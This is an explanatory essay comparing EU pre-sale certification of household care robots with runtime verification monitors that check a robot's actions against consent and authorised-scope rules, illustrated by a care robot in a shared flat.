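# Keeping autonomous robots within consent and authorised scope: runtime verification compared with certification before sale

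## What consent and authorised scope mean for a robot, and when they can be checked

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on the physical world without a person steering each step. Robot vacuum cleaners are a familiar example, and hospitals, care homes and households are beginning to use robots that carry and hand over objects and work within reach of people. Two practices are meant to keep such robots within bounds. Design-time certification assesses a robot's design and documents before its maker sells it. Runtime verification checks the robot's observed behaviour against a stated rule while it is working.

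Certification before sale and runtime verification are both established practices. Makers have certified machinery for decades, and engineers have built monitors for rovers and other machines. A monitor is a component that reads events from a robot and reports whether a rule holds. A newer proposal is that monitors could also check whether the people a robot affects have consented to what it does, but nobody has reported implementing this on a robot.

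### A care robot in a shared flat

Ms A has a care robot at home. She lets it tidy her kitchen and fetch her medicine between 08:00 and 20:00. She forbids it to enter the bedroom or throw anything away. A flatmate lives with her, and visitors come and go.

Those instructions set the robot's authorised scope, which consists of the actions, places and times that Ms A permits and those she excludes. Even this short list has gaps. Ms A never mentioned the hallway, for instance, but the robot must cross it to fetch a pill box from the bathroom. Most people would assume that permission to fetch the box covers the route. For a robot, somebody has to write down that permission or supply a rule for filling such gaps.

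Consent is a person's permission for a robot to do something that affects them, which they can limit or withdraw. For Ms A, consent and scope nearly coincide, because she both instructs the robot and lives with the results. The two differ once the robot affects anyone else. Safety is separate from both, because it concerns the risk to people's health, whatever anyone has permitted. Four things the robot might do on an ordinary day differ in whether they are within consent, within scope and safe.

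| What the robot does | Is it safe? | Is it within scope? | Did the affected person consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls into the empty bedroom at 10:00, touches nothing and leaves | Yes | No | No, Ms A ruled it out |
| Brings Ms A her medicine at noon, fast enough to knock her over | No | Yes | Yes, to the errand |
| Tidies the flatmate's private letters from the kitchen table into a drawer | Yes | Yes | No, nobody asked the flatmate |
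| Bins a visitor's empty paper cup because the visitor asks it to | Yes | No | Yes |

The bedroom visit harms nobody, so a safety assessor would not object to it, but Ms A's refusal still matters. In medical ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention in a competent adult's body or private sphere is impermissible without her consent, even if it would help her and even if she had agreed to it several times before changing her mind. A robot in an empty bedroom may or may not be a substantial intervention, but a lower probability of injury does not settle the question of Ms A's authority over the room.

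With the letters, the robot does exactly what Ms A told it to do. She can authorise it to tidy the kitchen, but she cannot consent on her flatmate's behalf. Formal treatments tend to assume that this problem does not arise. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) gives software agents a precise representation of consent, but for simplicity it assumes that only one party has authority over each resource, which does not fit a shared kitchen table very well.

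*More than just informed* (Chiang, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 360 people about smart-home data collection, focusing particularly on "incidental users", who live among devices they did not choose and may be unaware of them or feel pressed to agree. Respondents held the device's owner most responsible for obtaining consent. The survey did not test whether this view extends to robot arms, but if it does, Ms A, rather than the robot's maker, should have asked the flatmate.

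The paper cup is the reverse case, because the only person with a stake in it wants it gone, but the robot still breaks a rule by disposing of it. Ms A probably had her own belongings in mind when she banned disposal, but a scope check compares the action with the permission as it stands.

### What makes a permission a valid consent

The most detailed legal conditions for consent come from data protection law, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that apply the regulation, restates its four conditions in *Consent under GDPR* (2026). Consent that fails to meet any of them is invalid.

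Consent must be *freely given*, so the person must be able to refuse without suffering for it. If Ms A's care provider would cut back its human visits unless she took the robot, her agreement would be doubtful. Consent must be *specific*, with separate consents for separate purposes. The EDPB rejects "improving user experience" as too vague, and "helping around the flat" seems nearly as vague. It must be *informed*, which for data means knowing who is collecting what and why, and that one can withdraw consent. It must also be *unambiguous*, so the person must do something that clearly signals agreement. Silence, including the flatmate's failure to complain, does not count, nor does a pre-ticked box or scrolling down a page.

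Under Article 7 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Someone who set up a robot by talking to it should therefore be able to withdraw consent by talking to it. The same article requires an organisation relying on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. For robots, this is an argument for keeping some kind of record.

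Medical law developed similar conditions separately. Article 5 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) allows an intervention in the health field only after the person has given free and informed consent, which they may withdraw at any time. The person must first be told the purpose and nature of the intervention, its consequences and its risks. Someone deciding whether to let a robot lift her out of a chair needs this kind of information more than she needs the name of a data controller.

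She may also need to know things that the robot's appearance hides. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that closes its eyes as if it had stopped watching, while cameras elsewhere on its body keep recording.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person consents to another's action *under a certain description*. A patient who agrees to a doctor's touch as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for some other reason. Philosophers still dispute what determines which actions a given consent permits, and Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists this among the central questions. The same question arises when people give robots seemingly trivial instructions. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, imagines a resident who tells a household robot to "keep the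 house tidy" and whose machines then dispose of expired items, which most people would not consider part of tidying. Ms A's ban on throwing things away rules this out, but she said nothing about moving her kettle to a shelf she cannot reach.

Accounts of consent also differ on whether it is a state of mind, an outward act such as saying yes, or both, and this affects what a machine could check. Apeiron and colleagues adopt the hybrid view that it takes both, and treat an outward act as necessary for giving, changing or revoking consent. They tie each consent to a particular agent, action and goal, so changing any of these requires new consent. They also hold that consent persists without renewal, so a parent who lends a child the car and then falls asleep is still consenting. A robot can register an outward act, but if consent is fundamentally a state of mind, the robot has only evidence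 of consent, and that evidence can be wrong even when the act was recorded correctly.

### From data to physical action

Much of this carries over from data to robots, but three things change.

Withdrawing consent works differently for a robot than for data processing. When someone withdraws consent to data processing, the organisation must stop, and what it did beforehand stays lawful. Stopping the processing is nearly always possible and rarely dangerous. But if Ms A calls the robot off while it is carrying a pan of hot soup past her, stopping immediately may be the worst thing it could do. Withdrawal also can't reverse some completed actions, such as discarding an item, which Haklidir classes with surgical incisions as irreversible.

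Personal data and the body also have different defaults. An organisation can often process personal data lawfully without consent, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for doing so. Acting on a competent adult's body normally requires consent, and physical contact seems to make the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a doctor who studies a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk with one who carries out an intimate examination, both without asking. The two may interfere about equally with the patient's plans, but only the second is a grave wrong. Recording someone with a robot's camera is like looking at the mole, and touching them with its gripper is like the physical examination, so a signed privacy notice settles very little about whether the robot may touch them.

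Silence never counts as consent to the use of personal data, but people sharing a room constantly rely on tacit agreement. For example, a diner who leans back as the waiter reaches for the plate has agreed to let the waiter take it. A robot that needed a clear affirmative act before every such movement would be unbearable to live with, but without that requirement it has to guess what people want, and nobody has found a good compromise.

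Researchers in human-robot interaction ran into this problem while studying something close to manners: how near a robot may come, where it should look, when it may touch. Experiments had found, for example, that people generally like a robot to approach from the front. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, objected that such findings will not generalise until the field deals with consent, since few people would mind a robot coming from behind to push them out of the path of a car. They proposed consent as a research area of its own and borrowed its categories from tort law, the law of civil wrongs:

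- *Actual consent* is real willingness, which a person may state or show by conduct. Ms A holds out an empty glass, and the robot takes it.
- *Apparent consent* is a reasonable mistake. The flatmate pushes her plate aside to make room for a book, and the robot clears it away.
- *Presumed consent* covers cases where the actor knows the person has not agreed but reasonably believes that she would if asked, as when the robot steadies a visitor who trips.
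- *Constructive consent* overrides an actual objection on the ground that a reasonable person would agree. Their example is a police officer who keeps a driver waiting at the scene of an accident.

Only actual consent is consent in the full sense. On their account, apparent consent excuses an act that remains wrong. A monitor that treated all four as equivalent would be checking something much weaker than Ms A might suppose.

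Sarathy and colleagues also show how fine the distinctions can be. In one of their cases, a hospital cleaner clears a patient's room and throws out the empty takeaway boxes and some of the get-well cards. The cleaner needs no permission to throw out the boxes but might need it for the cards, and even asking about the cards could be inappropriate. A robot in doubt therefore may not always be able to ask again. They also note that robot vacuum cleaners already on the market recognise no-go areas, which are one component of authorised scope. Those machines have more trouble with temporary limits, such as a room that is off limits for one afternoon.

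Mona Naomi Lintvedt, a legal scholar at the University of Oslo, doubts that consent suits the purpose. In *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), she finds that robotics researchers use "consent" and "informed consent" interchangeably and concentrate on information, although a robot's body also intrudes on what she calls physical privacy. The thesis *Rethinking privacy in the age of social robots* makes a similar criticism of robot ethics in general. Lintvedt goes further and argues that valid consent to an AI-driven robot may be hard or even impossible to obtain, because people cannot easily understand what the robot can do or is meant to do. If she is right, a perfect comparison of the robot's actions with Ms A's recorded permissions would still be a good check of scope, but it would not establish whether Ms A had validly consented to anything.

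### Checking a design and checking a trace

Before sale, an assessor checks the robot's design and its documents: the drawings and software, the maker's risk assessment, the test results and the instructions for use. The findings apply to every unit built to that design. The assessor can establish that the robot can record a room as forbidden, that it detects doorways reliably and that a spoken "stop" halts it within a stated distance. Ms A decides that the door at the end of her hallway is the forbidden one only after she has bought the robot, so the assessor cannot establish this before sale.

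A check during operation examines a trace, the finite sequence of events that the monitor has observed so far. One morning's trace might run: 09:02, enters kitchen; 09:05, grips milk carton; 09:06, opens bin; 09:06, releases carton. The last event breaks Ms A's ban on disposal, and the monitor can report it at once. Preventing it takes runtime enforcement, which means blocking, changing or stopping an action, and here that would have to happen before the gripper released the carton. The trace covers one robot on one morning, so it does not show what the robot will do at noon. It also contains only what the sensors registered, which may not include whose carton it was.

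Engineers use mathematical methods both before sale and while the robot is running. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveys this work and concludes that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify an autonomous robot. One project it lists used model checking, an exhaustive search through the possible states of a model, to work towards certifying pilotless aircraft. Another built a tool that generates runtime monitors from formal descriptions, with an autonomous rover as its case study.

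The three questions about Ms A's robot can be answered at different times. An assessor can examine much of its safety before sale, and a monitor can watch for hazards later. For scope, the assessor can confirm that the robot accepts limits, but only the trace shows whether it kept to the limits Ms A set. Consent depends almost wholly on facts that arise in use. Before the sale there is no flatmate to ask, so an assessor could at most check that the robot has some means of asking, recording the answer and obeying a withdrawal. On Haklidir's reading, European law does not currently require even that: the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, obliges makers to assess the hazards of people and robots sharing a space, but does not require the robot to verify that those people have agreed to what it is doing.

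Some people who work on these problems emphasise certification before sale, the legal procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets the requirements, while others emphasise monitors that compare the robot's actions with formal rules as it works. Haklidir proposes an architecture called CoRVE, in which the monitor would check consent as well as safety. The two approaches can also be combined by treating the monitor as part of the product, so that whoever certifies the robot also certifies the monitor.

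## The case for certifying the robot before it is sold

Safety engineers would rather remove a hazard than watch for it. Suppose the arm of Ms A's robot moves at 1 metre per second, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to notice a hand in the way and brake. The gripper can travel up to 30 centimetres in that time, so a monitor may detect the collision but not prevent it. If the maker gears the arm so that it cannot exceed a quarter of that speed, the arm hits with at most a sixteenth of the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. This limit holds whether or not the robot notices the hand.

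Manufacturers, standards bodies and safety engineers have further reasons for certifying a robot before it is sold. A test house can press the same gripper against a force gauge a hundred times, and another can repeat the measurement and compare results. One company is legally responsible for the design, so an inspector or an injured person knows whom to contact first. Certification also gives a visitor who has never heard of the robot the same protection as its owner, and that protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time.

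In the EU, the legal basis for this approach is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which is about to replace a 2006 directive. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. This exclusion probably applies to robot vacuum cleaners, and a maker might argue that it applies to care robots too. The example below treats Ms A's robot as machinery, which is easier to defend if the maker also sells it to care homes.

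### From a list of hazards to a design

The maker carries out the risk assessment, which under the European Union's Regulation starts by setting the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the care robot, the intended use might be fetching, carrying and tidying objects of up to 2 kilograms on level indoor floors. Foreseeable misuse is use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as Ms A leaning on the robot to get out of her chair or a visitor's child climbing onto it. The maker must design the robot to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, so forbidding such use in the manual is not enough.

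Next the maker identifies the hazards, meaning potential sources of injury or damage to health. The gripper can trap a finger. The robot can tip over on a rug, spill hot soup or leave a bag where Ms A will trip over it. Psychological stress also counts, and Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that a robot's height alone might intimidate patients, children or older people. If the maker intends the robot's behaviour to evolve after the sale, the list must include the hazards the maker can foresee from that evolution.

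For each hazard, the maker estimates the risk from the severity and probability of the possible injury, then decides whether to reduce it. The Regulation gives no formula or pass mark for this. A trapped finger may be likely but minor, while a scald from a dropped pan is unlikely but serious, so two competent engineers could rank them differently. The claim that certification is repeatable is therefore stronger for force measurements than for judgements about which forces matter.

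The maker, however, must apply the remedies in a fixed order. With hot soup, it must first try to eliminate the hazard through the design, or at least minimise the risk, perhaps with a tray that accepts only lidded containers. It then adds protective measures for any remaining risk, such as a sensor that slows the robot near people when the load is hot. Only then does it turn to information, such as a warning to Ms A that a lidded container can still leak.

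The maker may also have to repeat the steps, because a remedy can create a new hazard. A heavier base, for example, stops the robot tipping over but makes it hit harder. Even after the steps are repeated, some risk may remain. Under the European Union's Regulation, if the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet every objective, the design must come as close as possible, so a robot can conform to the law and still be capable of hurting someone.

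### The file, the outside body and the CE mark

The maker records this work in a technical file and keeps it for at least ten years after putting the product on the market. The European Union's Regulation requires the file to contain the risk assessment, the drawings, the standards applied, the test results and the instructions for use. If sensor data control an autonomous machine's safety-related operations, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities, limitations and data, and how the maker developed, tested and validated the system.

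Someone must then show that the design meets the requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. Annex I of the Regulation determines whether the maker may do this alone or must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

| Position in Annex I | Examples | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Most machinery | The maker |
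| Part B | Chainsaws, some presses, devices that detect people | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards or EU common specifications covering all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Part A | Vehicle lifts, machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions | A notified body |

Two entries in Part A matter for robots. Both cover systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, meaning one meant to prevent or reduce a risk to health and safety. One entry covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. Suppose Ms A's robot has a learned vision system that slows the arm when a person comes near. A notified body must assess that system, but the maker may assess the rest of the robot without one, because the entry for built-in systems covers only the systems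 themselves.

The rest of the robot may include its least predictable part, because Annex I divides components by their role in safety, and a component with no such role can still be very hard to predict. For example, a neural network that decides whether a crumpled receipt is rubbish ensures no safety function, so no outside body has to examine it. The maker must still consider any danger it poses to health.

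It is also unsettled which learned systems count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Regulation does not define the term. It might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those trained beforehand and then frozen. Most machine-learning systems in use are frozen, so the broader reading would cover far more of them. The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by a compliance-software company updated in November 2026, the chapters of the Commission's guide released by then covered matters such as cybersecurity and vibration, but its editors had not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions.

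For systems in Part A, the usual route is a type-examination. The maker applies to one notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another, so it cannot apply to several at once and choose the most favourable result. The body studies the technical file, tests a specimen and, if satisfied, issues a certificate valid for at most five years. The maker must report changes that may affect conformity, and must stop selling the product if the body withdraws the certificate. A maker may instead have a notified body approve and supervise its whole quality system, or verify each unit.

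Finally, the maker signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product's compliance, and attaches the CE mark. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. Anyone can see the mark, but few people can audit the evidence for it. The EU Regulation allows national authorities to demand the file, and the source code of safety software if they need it to check compliance. The notified body generally needs the maker's agreement to release its evaluation report. Ms A would have to trust that an inspector had checked the evidence, or would check it if something went wrong.

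Trust in a maker's declaration of conformity may sometimes be misplaced. The French occupational safety institute INRS observes in *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026) that makers are putting autonomous machines on the market with these declarations although the technology has not fully matured and the machines vary in how well they integrate safety. A declaration is useful because it shows who has taken responsibility, but the maker's own assessment is often the only evidence behind it.

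### What the main standards test

The Regulation states its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires that a fault in a control system must not cause a hazardous situation, but it does not specify how many processors that takes. Standards provide the detail. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

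Much of this material has not yet been updated for the new law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), from January of that year, lists the standards the Commission wanted the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write or revise. By April 2026, a review of about 670 existing standards was nearly complete, according to draft minutes of the Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission expected to attach restrictions where old standards do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. It had not yet published its first list of standards under the Regulation.

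The same minutes show how slowly standards change. France had objected to the harmonised standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing data on rollover accidents, and the group postponed the matter to its next meeting. France also argued that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment, conflicts with the Regulation by allowing alternatives where physical guards are impractical. This question is pressing for a robot that hands people cups, because a guard around the gripper would stop them from taking the cup.

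The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reissued in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, including its stop functions and the limits on its speed and force. ISO's *Robotique — Exigences de sécurité — Partie 2* (2025) covers the installed application, from integration and commissioning to decommissioning. Part 1 excludes situations in which the public or non-professional adults may have access to the robot, and gives service robots and consumer products as examples.

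ISO 13482 fits her robot better. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry, machines that assist a person's movement and machines that carry people. It deals with hazards such as instability, battery charging, contact with a moving robot and incorrect autonomous decisions. ISO later drafted a revision to extend the standard to service robots in general.

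These standards establish which safety functions a robot needs. Two others, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, cover how reliably the control system must perform them. ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from *a* (the least demanding) to *e*. IEC 62061, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses safety integrity levels, and its level 2 allows the same range of failure rates as performance level *d*.

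To find the required level, an engineer can ask how serious an injury could be if the function fails, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. If the function that slows the care robot's arm near a person fails, the injury could be serious, because a blow could knock a frail person over. Exposure is frequent because Ms A lives with the robot. She could sometimes avoid the harm, if the arm is slow enough for her to step back. Those answers lead to level *d*. If she had almost no chance of avoiding the arm, the required level would be *e*.

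Level *d* requires an average probability of dangerous failure of at least one in ten million but less than one in a million per hour. Ms A's robot may work from 08:00 to 20:00, which is 4,380 hours a year. At the upper limit, the expected number of dangerous failures is

4,380 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0044 a year,

or about one in 228 years. For one household that is very reassuring. In 10,000 such households it would mean up to 44 dangerous failures a year, though each would injure someone only if a person was in the arm's way at the time and nothing else stopped it.

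The requirement also affects the hardware design. A single control channel that fails dangerously once in 30 years of continuous running has a failure rate of about 3.8 in a million per hour, nearly four times the limit. Engineers therefore commonly use two channels that check each other, so that one fault does not disable the function. An assessor can examine the circuit, the component data and the calculation without visiting Ms A.

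But the calculated figure of 0.0044 failures a year covers only the control system. It does not count mistakes that the vision software makes while every camera and processor is working as designed, such as failing to recognise a visitor kneeling under the table.

### Standards for AI and for humanoid robots

The AI standards that might close this gap are less mature. ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and a company can be certified under it without anyone testing a robot. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, is more relevant. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review the first class under existing functional-safety standards. For the second, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that achieve the required properties. For the third, they cannot yet identify such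 methods. As a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers guidance rather than requirements. ISO and IEC then began work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply the requirements.

CEN and CENELEC have also been writing standards for the EU's AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how they do this (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). It is uncertain how much these standards will matter for robots, because a July 2026 amendment provides for the rules on high-risk AI in machinery to come through the Machinery Regulation alone (KAN, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

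Humanoid robots raise a more basic difficulty, because a two-legged robot that balances actively may fall on somebody when its motors lose power. The European Union's Regulation normally expects a machine to cut power to its motors once it has stopped, which leaves a wheeled robot standing still. The Regulation permits a stop that keeps the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition, but a maker still needs to know how reliable the balancing must be.

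ISO is working on standards for robots of this kind, including ISO 25785-1. A September 2026 guide, summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), reviewed five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots and found that ISO had published none of them. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) lists missing rules and standards among the most frequently mentioned barriers to large-scale adoption of humanoids, and notes that users currently bear the risk of injury and damage from falls.

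A maker can sell a humanoid in Europe without a relevant standard, as long as it shows by other means that the design meets the Regulation's requirements. Annex I does not list humanoids, so if the robot's safety functions use no machine learning, the maker can generally assess compliance itself. People who favour certification would presumably want a standard first, which the law does not require.

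### What the certificate would cover in Ms A's kitchen

If the care robot passes, Ms A receives a declaration of conformity for the model, or a link to one, and a notified body holds a certificate for the vision system that slows the arm. The European Union's Regulation requires that certificate to include the maker, the type number, the standards applied, the dates and any conditions, and to state that the type meets the applicable requirements, but the certificate has no entry for the place where the robot will work.

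She could still learn a good deal from the tests behind the two documents, such as whether the arm stays below a stated force, whether the robot stays upright with a 2-kilogram load and whether the stop button works in every operating mode. But these results apply to the conditions the maker foresaw. If the instructions specify level floors and normal lighting, she learns little about how the robot will handle a loose rug in a dim corner by the fridge.

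An industrial robot is usually one part of a larger installation. The company that integrates it assesses the actual site, as the second part of ISO 10218 describes, so in a factory someone would check the rug. A household has no integrator, so unless a care provider sends someone to inspect the flat, the job falls to Ms A, who has the instructions and perhaps a phone number for support.

The documents would also not cover most of her own instructions. The risk assessment should have covered a robot that rushes at her with the medicine, but there is no reason for it to cover the empty bedroom, the flatmate's letters or the visitor's paper cup, because these don't normally involve a risk to anyone's health.

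This limit does not undermine the case for certification. Lift inspection is useful even though a lift certificate does not establish that passengers have permission to visit the fourth floor. A buyer would be wrong, however, to take the CE mark on a household robot as evidence that the robot will do only what the household has permitted.

### Whether anyone can certify behaviour that a robot learns

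Certification works best when the robot in the customer's home behaves like the one tested in the laboratory. A learned system may not, because it can respond differently to two scenes that look the same to a person. If it keeps learning, it will no longer be quite the system the assessor tested. Mahler warns that self-learned behaviour might go beyond the boundaries of the initial risk assessment, and that users, rather than makers, typically decide which tasks a robot performs and where.

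Engineers can reasonably reply that they do not need to predict each action if they can limit what the robot is able to do. Nobody knows which path the arm will take to the milk carton, but if its motors cannot produce enough force to break a bone, the assessor can rule out that injury from the arm's push on every path, including those the robot has not learned yet. The European Union's Regulation takes this approach. The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the robot is learning. The robot must also keep to a "defined task and movement space".

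Limits work well where harm depends on a physical quantity such as force, speed or temperature, but badly where it depends on what an object is. A robot that stays within its force and speed limits can still hand Ms A the wrong pill box. The maker could let the robot carry only a locked dispenser that it identifies by a code, which would remove much of the risk but also make the robot less useful. Limiting the robot's strength involves a similar trade-off, since a robot too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to lift a full pan.

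The reply also becomes circular when the limit itself depends on learning. If a learned vision system decides when the arm must slow down, somebody has to show that the vision system is reliable enough, and doing so by testing alone is very slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous errors occur less than once in a million hours, a tester needs about 3 million hours of representative operation with no dangerous errors, assuming that errors arise independently and at a constant rate. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years. If the maker retrained the vision system in the meantime, it would have to justify counting the earlier hours.

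A maker can avoid much of this difficulty by putting a simple force limit underneath the learned system. If that limit alone keeps the risk acceptably low, the vision system makes the robot more pleasant to live with but no longer ensures a safety function, so the notified body has no learned safety system to examine. Makers therefore have both a commercial and an engineering reason to keep machine learning out of the parts that protect people.

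## The case for checking the robot's actions while it works

A force limit protects Ms A from the robot's arm even in situations that nobody foresaw, but it cannot keep the robot out of her bedroom. Whether the robot stays out depends on what it does in the situations it meets in her flat, and there are far too many possible situations to test. If the flat contains 30 movable objects and each could be in any of ten places, there are 10³⁰ possible arrangements, before counting the people. A simulator that tried a million arrangements a second would need about 30 million billion years to try them all. Testers would skip nearly all of them, since the position of a teaspoon, for example, rarely matters, but they would have to know in advance which arrangements do matter.

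Researchers who work on runtime verification start from the difficulty of guaranteeing a robot's correct behaviour at design time. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) describes such a guarantee as "impractical or even impossible". Robots run into unexpected errors and change their surroundings by acting on them, and engineers struggle to build realistic models of places with people in them.

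A monitor avoids the problem by examining only the execution that happens. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) compares this with model checking, which has to establish that every execution the model allows satisfies the rule. All known methods for doing so can take exponentially long as the model grows. A monitor only has to check whether one trace satisfies the rule, which takes time polynomial in the trace's length. The result is exact for that trace and concerns the real robot rather than a model of it.

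### Two rules and a small machine

Engineers often write a monitor's rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms for time such as "always", "eventually" and "since". The room rule for Ms A's robot is that it never enters a room without valid permission. For the bedroom, that is

G (enter → (¬withdraw S grant))

where *grant* and *withdraw* are the events of Ms A giving permission for the bedroom and taking it back. G means "always", the arrow means "if ... then", ¬ means "not" and S means "since". In words: whenever the robot enters the bedroom, Ms A has at some point granted permission and has not withdrawn it since.

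The stop rule is that the robot stops within two seconds of a withdrawal:

G (withdraw → F≤2s stopped)

F≤2s means "at some moment in the next two seconds". "Stopped" also needs a definition. For a robot carrying hot soup, it should mean standing still and holding the pan level rather than cutting the power to the arm.

A program with four states can check the room rule. We assume that the rule applies each day and ends when the robot docks for the night.

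| State | Verdict | Ms A grants permission | Ms A withdraws it | Robot enters bedroom | Robot docks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission (start) | Undecided | Go to Permission | Stay | Go to Violation | Go to Day over |
| Permission | Undecided | Stay | Go to No permission | Stay | Go to Day over |
| Violation | Broken | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Day over | Holds | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |

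The program ignores all other events. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) builds monitors this way, as Moore machines in which each state outputs a verdict. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) introduced the three possible verdicts, true, false and inconclusive, for judging a partial observation of a running system.

One Tuesday, Ms A leaves her reading glasses by the bed and lets the robot fetch them.

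| Time | Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Ms A grants permission for the bedroom | Permission | Undecided |
| 14:01 | The robot enters the bedroom | Permission | Undecided |
| 14:03 | The robot leaves with the glasses | Permission | Undecided |
| 14:04 | Ms A withdraws the permission | No permission | Undecided |
| 20:00 | The robot docks | Day over | Holds |

If the robot had instead gone back in at 15:30 to straighten the duvet, the verdict would have changed to "broken" at once. Neither a new permission at 15:31 nor docking at 20:00 would have changed it back. Bollig proves that a final verdict stays the same whatever happens next, which suits consent well, because forgiving an intrusion is different from having allowed it.

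The monitor only has to store which of the four states it is in. It could run on a very cheap processor, and it would not need a log of everywhere the robot had been.

### What a finite trace can settle

If the robot never docked, the monitor could never return "holds", because even after ten years of compliance the robot might still enter the bedroom. The verdict on a compliant robot would stay "undecided" for its whole working life. Some monitors, as Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues describe, split this verdict into partial satisfaction and partial violation, so that an operator can at least see that the robot has complied so far.

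A single entry into a forbidden room, however, proves that the robot has broken the room rule, whatever it does afterwards. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that any violation can be established from a finite part of the execution. The term does not refer to injury, so a robot that enters a forbidden bedroom violates a safety property even if the room is empty and no harm is done.

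No finite trace can refute a rule that something good eventually happens. If the rule is that the robot eventually brings Ms A her glasses, and it has not done so by midnight, it might still do so at 00:01. A delivery would at least confirm that rule. No finite trace can confirm or refute the rule that the robot eventually stops after every withdrawal, because a robot that is still moving might stop in the next second, and one that has stopped might face another withdrawal tomorrow. The monitor therefore returns "undecided" forever.

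| Rule | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never enters the bedroom without permission | Yes | No |
| The robot eventually brings the glasses | No | Yes |
| The robot eventually stops after every withdrawal | No | No |
| The robot stops within two seconds of every withdrawal | Yes | No |

Bollig calls a rule monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation of events would still produce a final verdict. Bollig also shows that a computer can decide whether a rule is monitorable before the robot moves, so runtime verification involves a fair amount of analysis in advance.

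A runtime monitor cannot check the open-ended stopping rule, because the rule sets no deadline. Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*, met the same problem with a robot that had to recharge when its battery ran low, and solved it by adding a deadline. Someone still has to choose the deadline, and even two seconds may be too long if the robot is rolling towards the flatmate's foot.

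### Preventing a violation instead of reporting it

A monitor that only observes would alert Ms A at 15:30 that the robot was in her bedroom, but she would presumably prefer one that stopped it from entering.

The classic analysis of what a monitor can prevent comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider specified the rules as security automata, which are state machines much like the one for the bedroom. One automaton forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. It has no transition for sending after a read, so if the program then tries to send a message, the mechanism terminates the program before the message leaves.

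Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. They can check each step using only the trace so far, and switching a robot off cannot make it bring the glasses. Within that limit, the mechanisms combine easily. Each of Ms A's bans could have its own small automaton, and running the automata side by side would enforce all the bans.

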